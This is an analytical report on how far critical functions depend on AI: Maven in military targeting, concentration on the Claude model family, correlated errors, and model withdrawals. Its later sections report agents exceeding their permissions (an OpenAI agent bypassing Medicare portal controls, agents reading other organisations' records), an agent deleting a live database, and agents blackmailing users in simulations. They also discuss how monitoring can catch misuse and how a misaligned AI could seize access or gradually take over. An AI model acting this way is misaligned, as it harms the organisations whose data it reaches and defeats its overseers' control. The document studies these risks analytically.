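Maven has spread quickly. The May 2024 contract was for thousands of users at five commands, according to *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools* (Albon, 2024). A Pentagon official said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) that it had about 50,000 users by January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September.

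Most of these Maven users may not choose targets. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps also uses Maven for routine situation reports, which Marines used to file manually.

Dependence on Maven is probably growing faster than its authority. Stanley says it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems (Croxton, 2026, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*). The Army is also building it into training (Stenson, 2026, *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system*), so officers who learn their jobs on Maven may never practise without it.

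Terrill also reports that the military uses Maven to process about 6 million pages of text a day. At two minutes a page, reading that much would take 25,000 analysts working eight-hour shifts. That figure overstates the military's dependence on Maven, because the military presumably never read most of that text before and could manage without some of it.

Other countries are adopting Palantir's Maven system too. Poland has agreed to pay about $300 million over five years to use it in all its armed forces, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*. The Polish military will hold the servers and encryption keys, which protects its data, but it would probably still depend on Palantir for updates and repairs.

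### What program-of-record status changes

On 9 March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave officials until the end of September to make Maven a program of record, an established programme with its own line in the defence budget. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) quotes his memo at length. CJADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors, weapons and commanders in one network.

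The designation puts Maven in the Pentagon's five-year spending plan, moves its management to Stanley's office and transfers its contracts to the Army. Feinberg expects it to bring rigorous testing and clearer accountability. None of the reported provisions changes who approves a strike.

A former official told DefenseScoop that the military might start using Maven to command operations, instead of passing its suggested targets to people for review. The official thought that if Maven became the main command platform, the Pentagon could be locked into Palantir's product for a decade. By August, Stanley's office wanted to make Maven a cornerstone of command and control, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director* (2026).

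The Pentagon's broader AI strategy favours speed. Americans for Responsible Innovation reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a memo of 9 January 2026 that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". By "imperfect alignment" he may have meant AI systems whose aims differ from their users', or offices that haven't agreed on a common approach, but either way he considered moving too slowly the greater risk.

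The strategy also includes a project to develop AI agents for battle management, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The project is a plan and doesn't show that any agent can order an attack. US policy on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't require a person to approve every strike.

### Does human responsibility preserve control?

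Defenders of these systems argue that people stay in control as long as an official must approve each decision and answer for it. The argument has some merit, because a person can notice that a building on the screen is a school, and the threat of punishment gives that person a reason to look. In Michigan, findings that involved staff were wrong about half as often as those that did not.

The pace of the war in Iran is one reason for doubt. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. The think tank says this is ten times what was possible before. Terrill gives a figure of more than 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours, and Harper gives 13,000 in 38 days, or about one every four minutes.

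These averages don't show how long anybody spent on a target, because many teams work at once. If k teams share n targets equally over H hours, each team has

H × k / n

hours per target. With 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one team would have 86 seconds for each, but 50 teams would have 72 minutes. The strike rate on the first day was roughly three times the later average, perhaps because planners had prepared many of those targets in advance. Without the number of teams and the time they spent on each target, the public can't tell whether the reviews were careful.

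In April 2024, the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing unnamed intelligence officers, that a system called Lavender had marked thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each before authorising a strike. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts examined each target independently. If the officers were right, strikes that formally needed approval were in practice close to step 4.

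In three Dutch studies that Alon-Barkat and Busuioc published in 2023, one of them with civil servants, participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. People don't seem especially prone to defer to computers, at least when making a single decision in a calm setting. But an algorithm can give the same bad advice to thousands of officials, so an ordinary degree of deference does more damage than it would with a single human expert.

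Making an official formally responsible therefore seems to preserve human control only when the official has time, evidence that doesn't come from the system, and a real option to refuse. Officials handling benefit claims could often have all three, because a payment can usually continue for a few weeks while someone checks. A commander defending a ship against missiles may have none of them, so somebody would need to set limits on the system beforehand.

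Governments could measure much of their reliance on AI without revealing secrets. A benefits agency could publish how often officials reject an AI system's recommendations and how often appeals overturn the ones they accept. An army could slip false targets into its exercises, count how many its officers approve, and run some exercises with Maven switched off.

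## How many functions depend on one model family, and could it be withdrawn?

A model family, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a set of related models from one developer that share training methods and may share faults. If a family turned out to be faulty or misaligned, the damage would depend on how many functions used it and how quickly they could do without it. The Pentagon carried out something like a test of switching a family off in 2026, when it removed Claude from its classified systems. In June that year, a government order also cut off every customer's access to one of Anthropic's newest models in a single evening.

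### How one family reaches a bank or a hospital

A hospital can buy Claude directly from Anthropic or through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud service. It can also use another firm's product that contains Claude, perhaps without knowing it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) links to announcements of two such arrangements. Tata Consultancy Services will build Claude-powered products for clients in finance, healthcare and government, and DXC Technology will integrate Claude into systems that banks and airlines rely on.

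Customers may not know which model they are using, because a supplier can change the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Some resellers also let software switch models automatically. For example, Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* explains how customers can name fallback models. The customers of a firm that does this might not know.

timewell.jp relays a more serious allegation, that Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, forwarded users' requests to Claude without telling them and presented the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot had earlier denied a related charge of distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If the allegation is true, a company that bought Kimi to avoid depending on Claude still depended on it.

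Employers can also lose track of which AI systems their staff use. Thapa and colleagues call unapproved or undocumented use "shadow AI". They recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the models, data and other components inside a system. This would help a hospital find out what it depends on, as long as its suppliers kept the list up to date.

### Where organisations use Claude

Claude is probably the easiest model family to trace across sectors, because Anthropic publishes a lot about its models. The authority column uses the four-step scale.

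| Sector | Documented use | Authority |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Writing code at Anthropic and many other firms | Steps 2 to 4, depending on the project's settings |
| AI research | Running experiments and writing training code at Anthropic | Step 3 or 4 for much of the work |
| Cloud operations | Cursor, running Claude, deleted PocketOS's live database | Step 4 in practice, by accident |
| Cybersecurity | Mythos 5 looks for software flaws for selected partners | Unpublished, though finding a flaw needs only step 1 |
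| Defence | Sorting intelligence and helping to identify targets, until 2026 | Step 1, with people approving strikes |
| Finance, airlines, healthcare, government | Products from Tata Consultancy Services and DXC | Unpublished |
| Power grids | No documented control of equipment | None documented |

Americans for Responsible Innovation also cites reports that Claude was used in the US operation that captured Venezuela's former president, although its exact role is classified.

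Claude has the most documented authority over software and very little over physical equipment. But banks, hospitals and power companies all run software, so even a modest share of the market can reach most of them. If a function relies on m pieces of software, and each independently has a probability s of containing one family's model or code, the family reaches the function with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᵐ.

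With s = 0.4 and m = 5, this is about 92 percent. The independence assumption is generous. Reaching a function is also much less than controlling it, since one of the five pieces might only format reports.

### Shares by spending, users and tokens

Estimates of a model family's market share depend heavily on what they count. Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic received 40 percent of business spending on language models, OpenAI 27 percent and Google 21 percent, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and so had an interest in a high figure for it.

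OpenAI was far ahead in number of users. It claimed 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, and Google claimed 650 million monthly users of its Gemini app around the same time. These figures can't be converted into market shares, because many people use both and a monthly count is easier to inflate than a weekly one. Anthropic described Fable 5 as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" three days after its release, but that figure must count everyone who could have tried it.

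Token counts give a different result. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), an unsigned blog post, tallied June 2026 traffic on OpenRouter, a service that lets developers send requests to hundreds of models. In the last full week of the month, DeepSeek's models accounted for 22.1 percent of the tokens, Anthropic's for 17.6 percent, Xiaomi's for 15.1 percent and OpenAI's for only 4.5 percent. OpenRouter is a poor sample of the whole market because large companies often buy directly from model developers or through their cloud provider.

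Token prices also vary widely. Codesota's *One year of OpenRouter* (2026) notes that the more expensive vendors' tokens cost 10 to 30 times more. If a vendor with 17.6 percent of tokens charged ten times as much per token as everyone else, it would receive about 68 percent of the spending.

A concentration index turns a set of shares into one number. Economists call it the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, and it is the sum of the squared shares:

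H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

If three model families have 40, 30 and 30 percent of the market, H, the sum of the squared market shares, is 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.34. This is the chance that two buyers pick the same family if they choose independently and in proportion to those shares. Menlo's spending figures give an H of about 0.28, so under the same assumptions two critical functions would share a family about one time in four. The OpenRouter figures give about 0.14, or about one time in seven.

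The true chance is probably higher, because buyers copy one another and use the same consultants and cloud companies. It can be much higher within one sector. In British finance, for instance, the three model suppliers that firms named most often in 2024 accounted for 44 percent of all mentions.

None of these measures counts critical functions. Spending seems the least bad, because a company that has built a model into its operations usually has to pay for it. But spending still gives a lot of weight to programmers, whose agents use huge numbers of expensive tokens.

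Spending is also spread across the models within a family. In Ramp billing data reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison, Opus 4.8 accounted for 28 percent of spending on Anthropic's models in July 2026 and Sonnet 4.6 for 8.3 percent. Withdrawing one model would therefore leave most of the spending on the family in place. That may be convenient for customers, but it would not solve a problem that all the models share.

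### Similar models make similar mistakes

Buying from several developers protects a company only if their models fail on different things. Suppose two models each make a mistake on a fraction p of cases, and ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. Both are wrong on a fraction

p² + ρ × p × (1 − p)

of cases. If p is 10 percent, two unrelated models are both wrong 1 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.5, they are both wrong 5.5 percent of the time, so most of the benefit of a second opinion has gone.

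*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Models that picked at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same developer had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors even when different developers had built them.

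*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar trend, and also found that models used as judges favoured answers from models similar to themselves. Both results weaken the case for having one company's model check another's. However, results on test questions may not apply to real tasks such as drug orders, and developers may train on much the same public tests, which could make their models look more alike than they are at ordinary work.

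Researchers call widespread reliance on the same system algorithmic monoculture. It can do harm even when the shared system is the best available. In a model by Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), employers who all switch to a more accurate hiring algorithm can end up with worse employees overall, because they no longer judge candidates independently. If the algorithm underrates a good candidate, every employer rejects that person.

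In their 2026 review, Thapa and colleagues extend this concern to infrastructure, where a compromised model or component could create a common weakness in otherwise unconnected organisations. The review is a qualitative synthesis and doesn't estimate how often this happens. Few studies seem to have directly measured correlated AI errors in working power companies, hospitals or ports.

### A shared fault is not a conspiracy

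Copies of a model can fail together without any contact. Suppose a new version misreads European dates. A hospital's copy schedules a delivery for 4 March instead of 3 April, and a port's copy misplaces a container for the same reason. An investigator who saw both errors in the same week might suspect coordination, even though neither copy had any information about the other.

Deliberate coordination requires the copies to pursue a common aim and fit their actions together. They could do this by sending messages or waiting for a public signal. They might need neither if each copy could predict what the others would do by considering what it would do itself. Copies in a misaligned family could also all pursue the same bad aim separately, without adjusting to one another, which would fall short of deliberate coordination.

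An investigator could give each copy the same input in isolation. A shared fault should appear every time, whereas coordinated behaviour might change when the copies can't communicate or when the signal is missing. The result wouldn't be conclusive, because a capable model might recognise the test. Cutting communication between copies would disrupt some kinds of coordination but do nothing about the dates.

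### CrowdStrike and the reach of one supplier

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Microsoft estimated that these were less than 1 percent of all Windows machines, yet airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments and some emergency call centres had trouble answering calls. Parametrix, which insures companies against cloud outages, put the direct losses of the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

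The share of under 1 percent did not reflect this, because CrowdStrike's customers included many organisations that provide critical services. Part of its software also ran with unusual privileges in the Windows kernel, so one error could crash the whole machine.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but machines that had crashed often couldn't download the repair, and technicians had to fix many of them by hand. Delta Air Lines took about five days to recover.

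A language model that runs in its developer's data centre is easier to restore than the computers that CrowdStrike's update disabled, because the developer can fix it in one place. Agents with permission to change other systems are closer to the CrowdStrike case, because withdrawing the model stops them from making further changes but doesn't restore a database they have already deleted. CrowdStrike sent its update to everybody at once, and a gradual release would have limited the damage. Gradual release also works for new versions of a model, especially if customers can stay on the old one for a while.

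### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Dependence on a model can be estimated from the time needed to replace it, the quality of the fallback and the loss in the meantime. If a function normally produces v a day, the fallback produces a fraction q of that, and replacement takes T days, the loss is roughly

v × (1 − q) × T.

A records office that works at 90 percent of its normal rate for 30 days loses three days' output. A pharmacy that works at 20 percent for two days loses only 1.6 days' output, but patients could die, so v has to reflect more than the number of orders.

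Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US government ordered it to keep Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, from all foreign nationals. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Some US organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 a few days earlier.

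The withdrawal immediately affected other companies' products. *Duo* (2026), an incident report from GitLab, which sells tools for programmers, records that people who selected Fable in GitLab's chat got an error. They could choose another model manually, and GitLab then removed Fable from the menu. The reseller Vercel also cut off Fable but kept offering Anthropic's other models, according to its *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway*.

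Many users seem to have gone back to an older Claude model. Mint's *Indian AI startups confront new risks after Anthropic pulls Fable 5* reports that a health research group in India that had planned to test Fable returned to Opus 4.8. The Next Web reports that developers reverted to GPT-5.5 or earlier Opus models, but gives no numbers.

*Quantitative Analysis* argues that the main beneficiary was GLM, a Chinese family. Between the week of Fable's release and the end of June, Anthropic's share of OpenRouter traffic fell from 20.7 to 17.6 percent, while GLM's rose from zero to 6.7 percent. The figures don't support this very well:

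- GLM-5.2 came out on 16 June with a low price and freely available weights, so it would have gained users anyway.
- GLM's starting share wasn't zero. The post's own daily figures, about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, imply a share of nearly 2 percent.
- Anthropic's traffic at the end of June was still about 23 percent higher than in the week before Fable's release (5.63 trillion tokens compared with about 4.6 trillion).

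Shares also can't show where any individual customer went. The evidence is consistent with customers switching to a mixture of older Claude models, GPT-5.5 and GLM. Older Claude models were probably the most common choice among people who already paid Anthropic.

Fable's withdrawal is weak evidence that critical functions can easily lose a model family. Fable had been available for three days, so hardly anyone could have come to depend on it, and the rest of the family stayed online. A better test would be to remove a model that thousands of companies had used for a year, along with the rest of its family.

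Switching models may not have removed the danger that worried the government. The order followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic says its tests showed that several other models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result. If it's right, many customers replaced Fable with a model that could also find those flaws.

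The order also worked because Anthropic ran the model itself. By contrast, anyone can download GLM-5.2 and keep a copy. This protects customers from a sudden withdrawal, but it also means nobody could recall the model if it proved dangerous.

### The Pentagon's slow exit from Claude

The US military's case is a better test of dependence. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reports that on 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to do so.

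The Pentagon missed the deadline. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, estimated that it had moved about 90 percent of the work off Anthropic, according to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The department later confirmed that it had stopped using Anthropic's AI. Punto Informatico's *Claude di Anthropic non viene più usato dal Pentagono* reports a delay of about a month, while MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI After Court Upholds Supply Chain Risk* reports that use ended eight months after the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. By either account, replacement took more than half a year.

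Accounts conflict on when the Maven Smart System stopped using Claude. Michael said Maven had moved off Claude "months ago". *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs as part*, by Rozouvan and Barton, reports that the Marine Corps had already ruled out using Claude in Maven by 20 March. But Punto Informatico blames the delay on the removal of Claude from Maven. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"* cites a BBC report that the department was still using Claude for research, analysis and intelligence the week before the end. Perhaps Maven changed models early and the other uses took longer.

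A source close to Palantir, which makes Maven, told Scientific American that swapping the model itself was simple. The difficulty was everything people had built around Claude, such as instructions, connections to data and checks on its output. Circlo reports that the chief executive of an outside contractor expected it to take 12 to 18 months to recertify a replacement for classified networks. The withdrawal was faster than that, but it isn't clear whether his estimate was too high or the Pentagon shortened the process.

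Michael said that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were the replacements in Maven, and that Maven's users preferred new versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok faster than both. He was a party to the dispute, so he had reason to describe the replacements favorably. According to Circlo, however, some staff went back to processing data by hand in Excel, and programmers were frustrated to lose Claude Code.

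The loss was probably much smaller than in a sudden withdrawal, because the military kept using Claude while it prepared replacements. It reportedly used Claude to support operations against Iran, months after officials had called the supplier a risk to national security. If officials had discovered in March that Claude was sabotaging its work, they would have faced a much worse choice between continuing to use it and withdrawing it before replacements were ready.

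Michael admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake. A single supplier gives a concentration index of 1, and three equal suppliers would lower it to 0.33. But adding suppliers would not remove the danger that a federal appeals court identified in September when it upheld Anthropic's designation as a supply chain risk. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory push updates to it, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). OpenAI and xAI also train their own models and could in theory push updates to them.

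### When a model goes down for an afternoon

Ordinary outages are more common and much shorter. On 10 June 2025, a routine update disconnected many of OpenAI's servers from the network, and ChatGPT had problems for much of the day. People with an urgent task could try another chatbot, and others could wait. An outage of a few hours therefore reveals little about functions that could cope for a day but not for a month.

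The alternatives need enough spare computing power. If a family with share s fails and its users move to the others in proportion to their size, each of the others has to handle

s / (1 − s)

more work than before. With s at 40 percent, that is 67 percent more. On 4 June 2024, Claude and the search service Perplexity both had trouble on the same day as a long ChatGPT outage. A flood of ChatGPT users may have been the reason, though neither company confirmed it.

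Rival models can also depend on the same supplier. In November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large part of the web, made both ChatGPT and Claude unavailable to many people. A hospital that used one and kept the other as a backup could have lost access to both.

### Who remembers how to do the work

People are the other fallback, and there is some evidence that they lose skills when they work with automation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors at four Polish clinics performed without AI, before and after the clinics introduced an AI system that points out possible growths. Doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of these colonoscopies before the introduction and 22.4 percent after. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

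Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. Their hand-flying was a little rusty but mostly sound. They had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was and deciding what to do next, especially if their minds tended to wander while the automation flew. By analogy, a pharmacist who relies on automation may still be able to count tablets but be slower to notice that an order makes no sense.

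New staff may never acquire the skill. In an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50 percent on a test afterwards, compared with 67 percent for those without one. Some who asked the assistant for explanations did well, so the result depends partly on how people use the assistant.

The main counterargument is that nobody needs the old skills as long as another model can take over. Models from different developers accept similar requests in ordinary language, and a programmer can often switch between them by editing a line of code. GitLab's users switched models from a menu. Punto Informatico reports that Meta and Microsoft have told staff to use Claude less and in-house tools more to save money. This suggests that large companies expect to manage without Claude.

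Access to several model families is a good safeguard against one supplier going bankrupt or raising its prices. It is much weaker if several families share a fault, or if people stop trusting language models in general. A hospital with contracts for three model families could lose any one of them without much trouble, but if it lost all three and had no pharmacist who could process orders by hand, it would have no way to process them.

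## How can measures from different sectors be compared?

Exchanges measure AI use in trades, software companies in lines of code, freight brokers in tasks and payment companies in dollars. Sixty percent of trades can't sensibly be compared with 60 percent of lines of code. Nor do these figures show whether a hospital where nobody can process drug orders by hand has a worse problem than a bank whose coding agents can change its trading program. A comparison has to start by asking the same questions about each function.

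### Five questions about each function

1. What share of the function's decisions does AI make?
2. What share of those decisions take effect without a person's approval?
3. How much of the AI's part belongs to a single model family?
4. How much harm could the system do before somebody corrected it?
5. How long would it take to remove the system and run the function another way?

The four-step scale only ranks levels of authority. Step 4 doesn't represent twice as much authority as step 2, so the step numbers can't be used in a formula. The second question therefore asks for the share of AI decisions at step 3 or 4, which can be used in one.

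Correcting a system means stopping a bad action, while removing it means managing without it. A rough estimate of the harm before correction is

r × (t₁ + t₂),

where r is the harm done per hour, t₁ is the time needed to notice the problem and t₂ is the time needed to stop it. Thapa and colleagues include the delay between detection and containment among their five criteria for judging AI in critical infrastructure. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so every minute of confusion was expensive. The formula works badly for harm that stays hidden, such as a wrong relay setting that does nothing until the next short circuit.

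Harm is also measured in different units, including dollars, megawatts and deaths. Stein's ratings of what is at stake in different jobs run from 0 to 100, and anything above 75 counts as high-stakes. Such a scale can rank jobs, but a job that scores 80 isn't necessarily twice as dangerous as one that scores 40.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. They describe one model family's part in trading and in software development.

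| | Trading | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Share of decisions AI makes | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Share of those that need no approval | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Share of the AI's part held by one family | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Product | 0.011 | 0.075 |
| Average | 0.51 | 0.43 |

The product estimates what share of all decisions the family makes without approval. Software scores about seven times higher than trading, although AI makes twice as large a share of decisions in trading as in software. In this example, most trading AI consists of unrelated programs from many firms, so a fault in one family would affect only about 1 percent of trading decisions.

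This ranking is sensitive to the family's share of AI's part in trading. If that share rises from 0.02 to 0.2, trading scores 0.108 and overtakes software. The two scores are equal at a share of about 0.14, which the family could reach if a few large firms adopted the same model.

The product is also accurate only if the family has the same authority as the other AI in the function. In trading, the family's true share of unapproved decisions could be anywhere from 0, if it only gives advice, to 0.012, if none of its decisions need approval. For software, the same three inputs are consistent with anything from 0 to 0.15, so it is uncertain which function has the larger share. Finding out would require measuring the family's unapproved decisions directly.

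### What multiplication and addition assume

Multiplying the factors makes each one necessary. If the family has no part in trading, the product is zero no matter how automated trading is. This suits a question about what one misaligned family could do.

Adding factors, as an average does, lets a high value on one make up for a low value on another. Trading has the highest average in the table, and it would still average 0.5 if the family had no part in it, so the average makes no sense as a measure of the family's influence. An average of the first two factors could be a reasonable rough measure of how much people have handed over to AI of any kind.

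Neither calculation includes harm. Multiplying by the possible harm would help, but it would also hide the difference between rare disasters and frequent, smaller losses. Suppose one system has a 1 in 10 chance each year of losing $1 million, and another has a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $10 billion. Both have an expected loss of $100,000 a year. A large hospital group could pay for the first loss out of its budget, but the second would bankrupt it.

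Averages across a sector have a similar problem. If 999 hospitals don't let AI make any decisions and one lets an agent dispense morphine without supervision, the average across all 1,000 is close to zero.

Publishing the answers separately, as a profile, is safer. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (Simons, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for companies that deploy agents. It distinguishes vulnerability (conditions that make society more exposed to a risk), coping capacity (the ability to respond and recover straight after a failure) and adaptive capacity (longer-term preparation), and applies this scheme to Microsoft's public documents. In these terms, the first four questions above are mostly about vulnerability and the fifth is about coping capacity. None of the five covers whether an organisation learns from its failures, so a fuller profile would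 add that.

Here is a rough profile of general-purpose models in five real functions. The entries are judgements from the evidence on each sector.

| Function | AI's share | Usual authority | One family's share | Harm before correction | Time to remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software at Anthropic | Large | Step 3 or 4 for much AI research | Very high | Could reach many customers | Untested |
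| Trading at large regulated firms | Very small | Step 1 | Unknown | Small, unless many traders follow the same advice | Probably short |
| Transmission grid control | None documented | Step 1 | Unknown | Small, unless operators follow bad advice | Probably short |
| Shopping by agents | Tiny | Step 2 by default | Unknown | Limited by spending caps | Short, since people can shop |
| US military targeting | Unpublished | Step 1, with people approving strikes | Unpublished | Deaths | Possibly months |

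Software at Anthropic has the highest known values in the first three columns, but a mistake in military targeting could kill people within minutes. Anyone building a single index would have to decide how to weigh lines of code against deaths. The missing values are also informative, because companies and governments could publish most of them without revealing how their systems work.

### When access leads to more access

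These five questions apply to each function separately, so they don't cover whether a system can use its access in one function to get access in another.

Suppose a company has two AI agents. One pays approved invoices of up to $10,000. The other can merge changes to the programs that run payments, payroll and the warehouse. This coding agent can affect all three functions, and it could delete the $10,000 limit. But if each function is scored separately, the payments agent looks more dangerous because it handles money.

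A list of each agent's permissions may not show everything the agent can reach. Help Net Security reports that Arrakis, which sells security for agents, found that some agents could pass a task to another agent that has different credentials. The first agent then receives results that its own permissions might not have allowed it to get, even though no permissions are transferred. Arrakis also found agents connected to services that their listed connections left out.

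A simple way to account for AI in one function affecting another is to map which functions can change which others. Each function then counts as at least as exposed as any function that can alter it without approval. This rule will sometimes overstate exposure, but it would stop a bank from describing its trading as safe on the grounds that its AI agents only edit the trading software.

A map of software wouldn't show every way that one sector can affect another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that influence over the economy, culture or the state can be used to gain influence over the others. Its examples include the tobacco industry, which used its money to shape laws and public attitudes. Companies that profit from AI could likewise lobby for rules that allow more of it.

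### Does a misaligned system need granted access?

People could agree on all six answers and still disagree about what matters most for safety. One position, which Stein's reasoning supports, is that the access people have already granted would give a misaligned system a large advantage. Stein reasons that the underlying model determines whether an agent tends to misbehave, but its tools determine whether it can turn that tendency into harm. For example, an agent that can only reason might deceive its user, but it can't delete a database itself.

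The best evidence for this position comes from accidents, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database, which show how much damage an agent with access can do. They are weaker evidence about deliberate misbehaviour, and the cases Stein cites of misaligned agents blackmailing users happened in simulations.

The main objection is that a sufficiently capable system can take whatever access it needs. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but they accept part of this objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They were writing about people who misuse AI, but the same would be true of a misaligned system acting from outside.

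Events in 2026 made this objection harder to dismiss. *How Cos. Using AI Agents Can Avoid Protected Data Incidents* (Carlson, 2026) notes that AI agents in training or evaluation entered other organisations' systems without permission. One OpenAI agent reached non-public files on Australia's Medicare statistics portal, although no patient records were found, according to *OpenAI Agent Bypassed Australian Medicare Portal Controls to Access Non-Public Files* (The Hacker News, 2026). Help Net Security reports that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI evaluations. In October, India's cybersecurity agency warned that developers' agents had read confidential records at Indian organisations, according to *The AI Agent That Reads Your Data May Belong To Someone Else*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review.

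These incidents show that an agent can reach more than its permissions allow, so any inventory of granted access is a minimum estimate of agents' actual access. A company that has banned AI could still be exposed to somebody else's agent.

These accounts don't show that granted access is unimportant, because the developers had already given the agents computers to run on and tools to act with. The incidents mostly involved reading files, and in one case altering a database, which is much more limited than running a pharmacy or a power grid. Nobody seems to have published how many attempts failed, so the success rate is unknown. The Indian agency didn't claim that the agents had malicious aims.

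Getting into a system is also easier than controlling it. Eurasia Review describes a separate campaign, directed by criminals, in which AI helped to compromise 395 organisations in 48 countries. The attackers didn't gain administrative control of the network at most of the victims identified. A misaligned system wouldn't need to gain that control in an organisation that had already given it to its own agent.

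The earlier illustration of a six-step plan from outside and a two-step plan from inside gives a rough idea of when the objection becomes decisive. If each step succeeds with probability p, granted access raises the chance of success by

p² − p⁶.

This difference peaks at about 38 percentage points when p is about 0.76, and is less than 4 points when p is 0.99. On these assumptions, granted access matters little only if systems almost always succeed at breaking in, and the 2026 incidents don't show that they do.

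The objection also does not account for dependence. A hospital can disconnect an intruder more easily than an AI agent that runs its pharmacy, regardless of how either gained access.

### Do logs and limits make integration safer?

Defenders of integration can reply that official access helps the people who monitor AI agents. An authorised agent can have its own identity, a spending limit, a log of its actions and an off-switch, while an intruder has no reason to use any of these.

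The Indian cases partly support this reply. According to Eurasia Review, none of the affected organisations noticed the agents, and the developers found out by reviewing their own agents' work. The developers' oversight did detect the access, but only after the agents had read the records.

Logs are much better at catching repeated misuse than a single act. If a reviewer has an independent probability d of spotting each harmful action, the chance of catching at least one of k actions is

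1 − (1 − d)ᵏ.

If a reviewer has a 1 percent chance of catching any one harmful action, they have a 63 percent chance of catching an agent that steals 100 small payments, but only a 1 percent chance of catching one that makes a single disastrous change. Hard limits and delays are more useful against the single change because they don't rely on anybody noticing it in time.

Integration also doesn't guarantee the safeguards exist. Arrakis found that 70 percent of the agents it examined had at least one sensitive connection, such as cloud storage. Of those agents, 99.4 percent had no verified protection against data leaving through that connection. Some may have had protection that Arrakis couldn't verify, and Arrakis has an interest in alarming figures. Even so, the reply works best for agents that take small, reversible actions under limits they can't change, and a company shouldn't assume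 its agents are like this.

### Could dependence matter more than a seizure of power?

The gradual loss of human influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe could happen even if no AI system exceeded its permissions. In the United States, workers receive about 60 percent of GDP and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent, so businesses still need people to do the work and buy the results. If AI took over most of the work, people might still vote and strike, but with less effect.

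Their best historical evidence comes from states funded mainly by oil revenue. These governments depend less on taxing their citizens and can become less responsive to them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) similarly classes gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many systems. If so, checking each agent for bad behaviour wouldn't prevent it.

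The large economic measures show little sign of this process so far. Kulveit and colleagues note that the share of US income going to labour has been stable for over a century. They suggest tracking how much AI systems spend without supervision, which shopping agents have barely begun to do. But their argument concerns AI that can replace people in nearly every role, so current figures can't refute it.

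The main criticism of gradual scenarios is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but omit feedback that corrects it, such as protest and political conflict. The US dockworkers' contract that limits automation at ports is a small example of corrective feedback.

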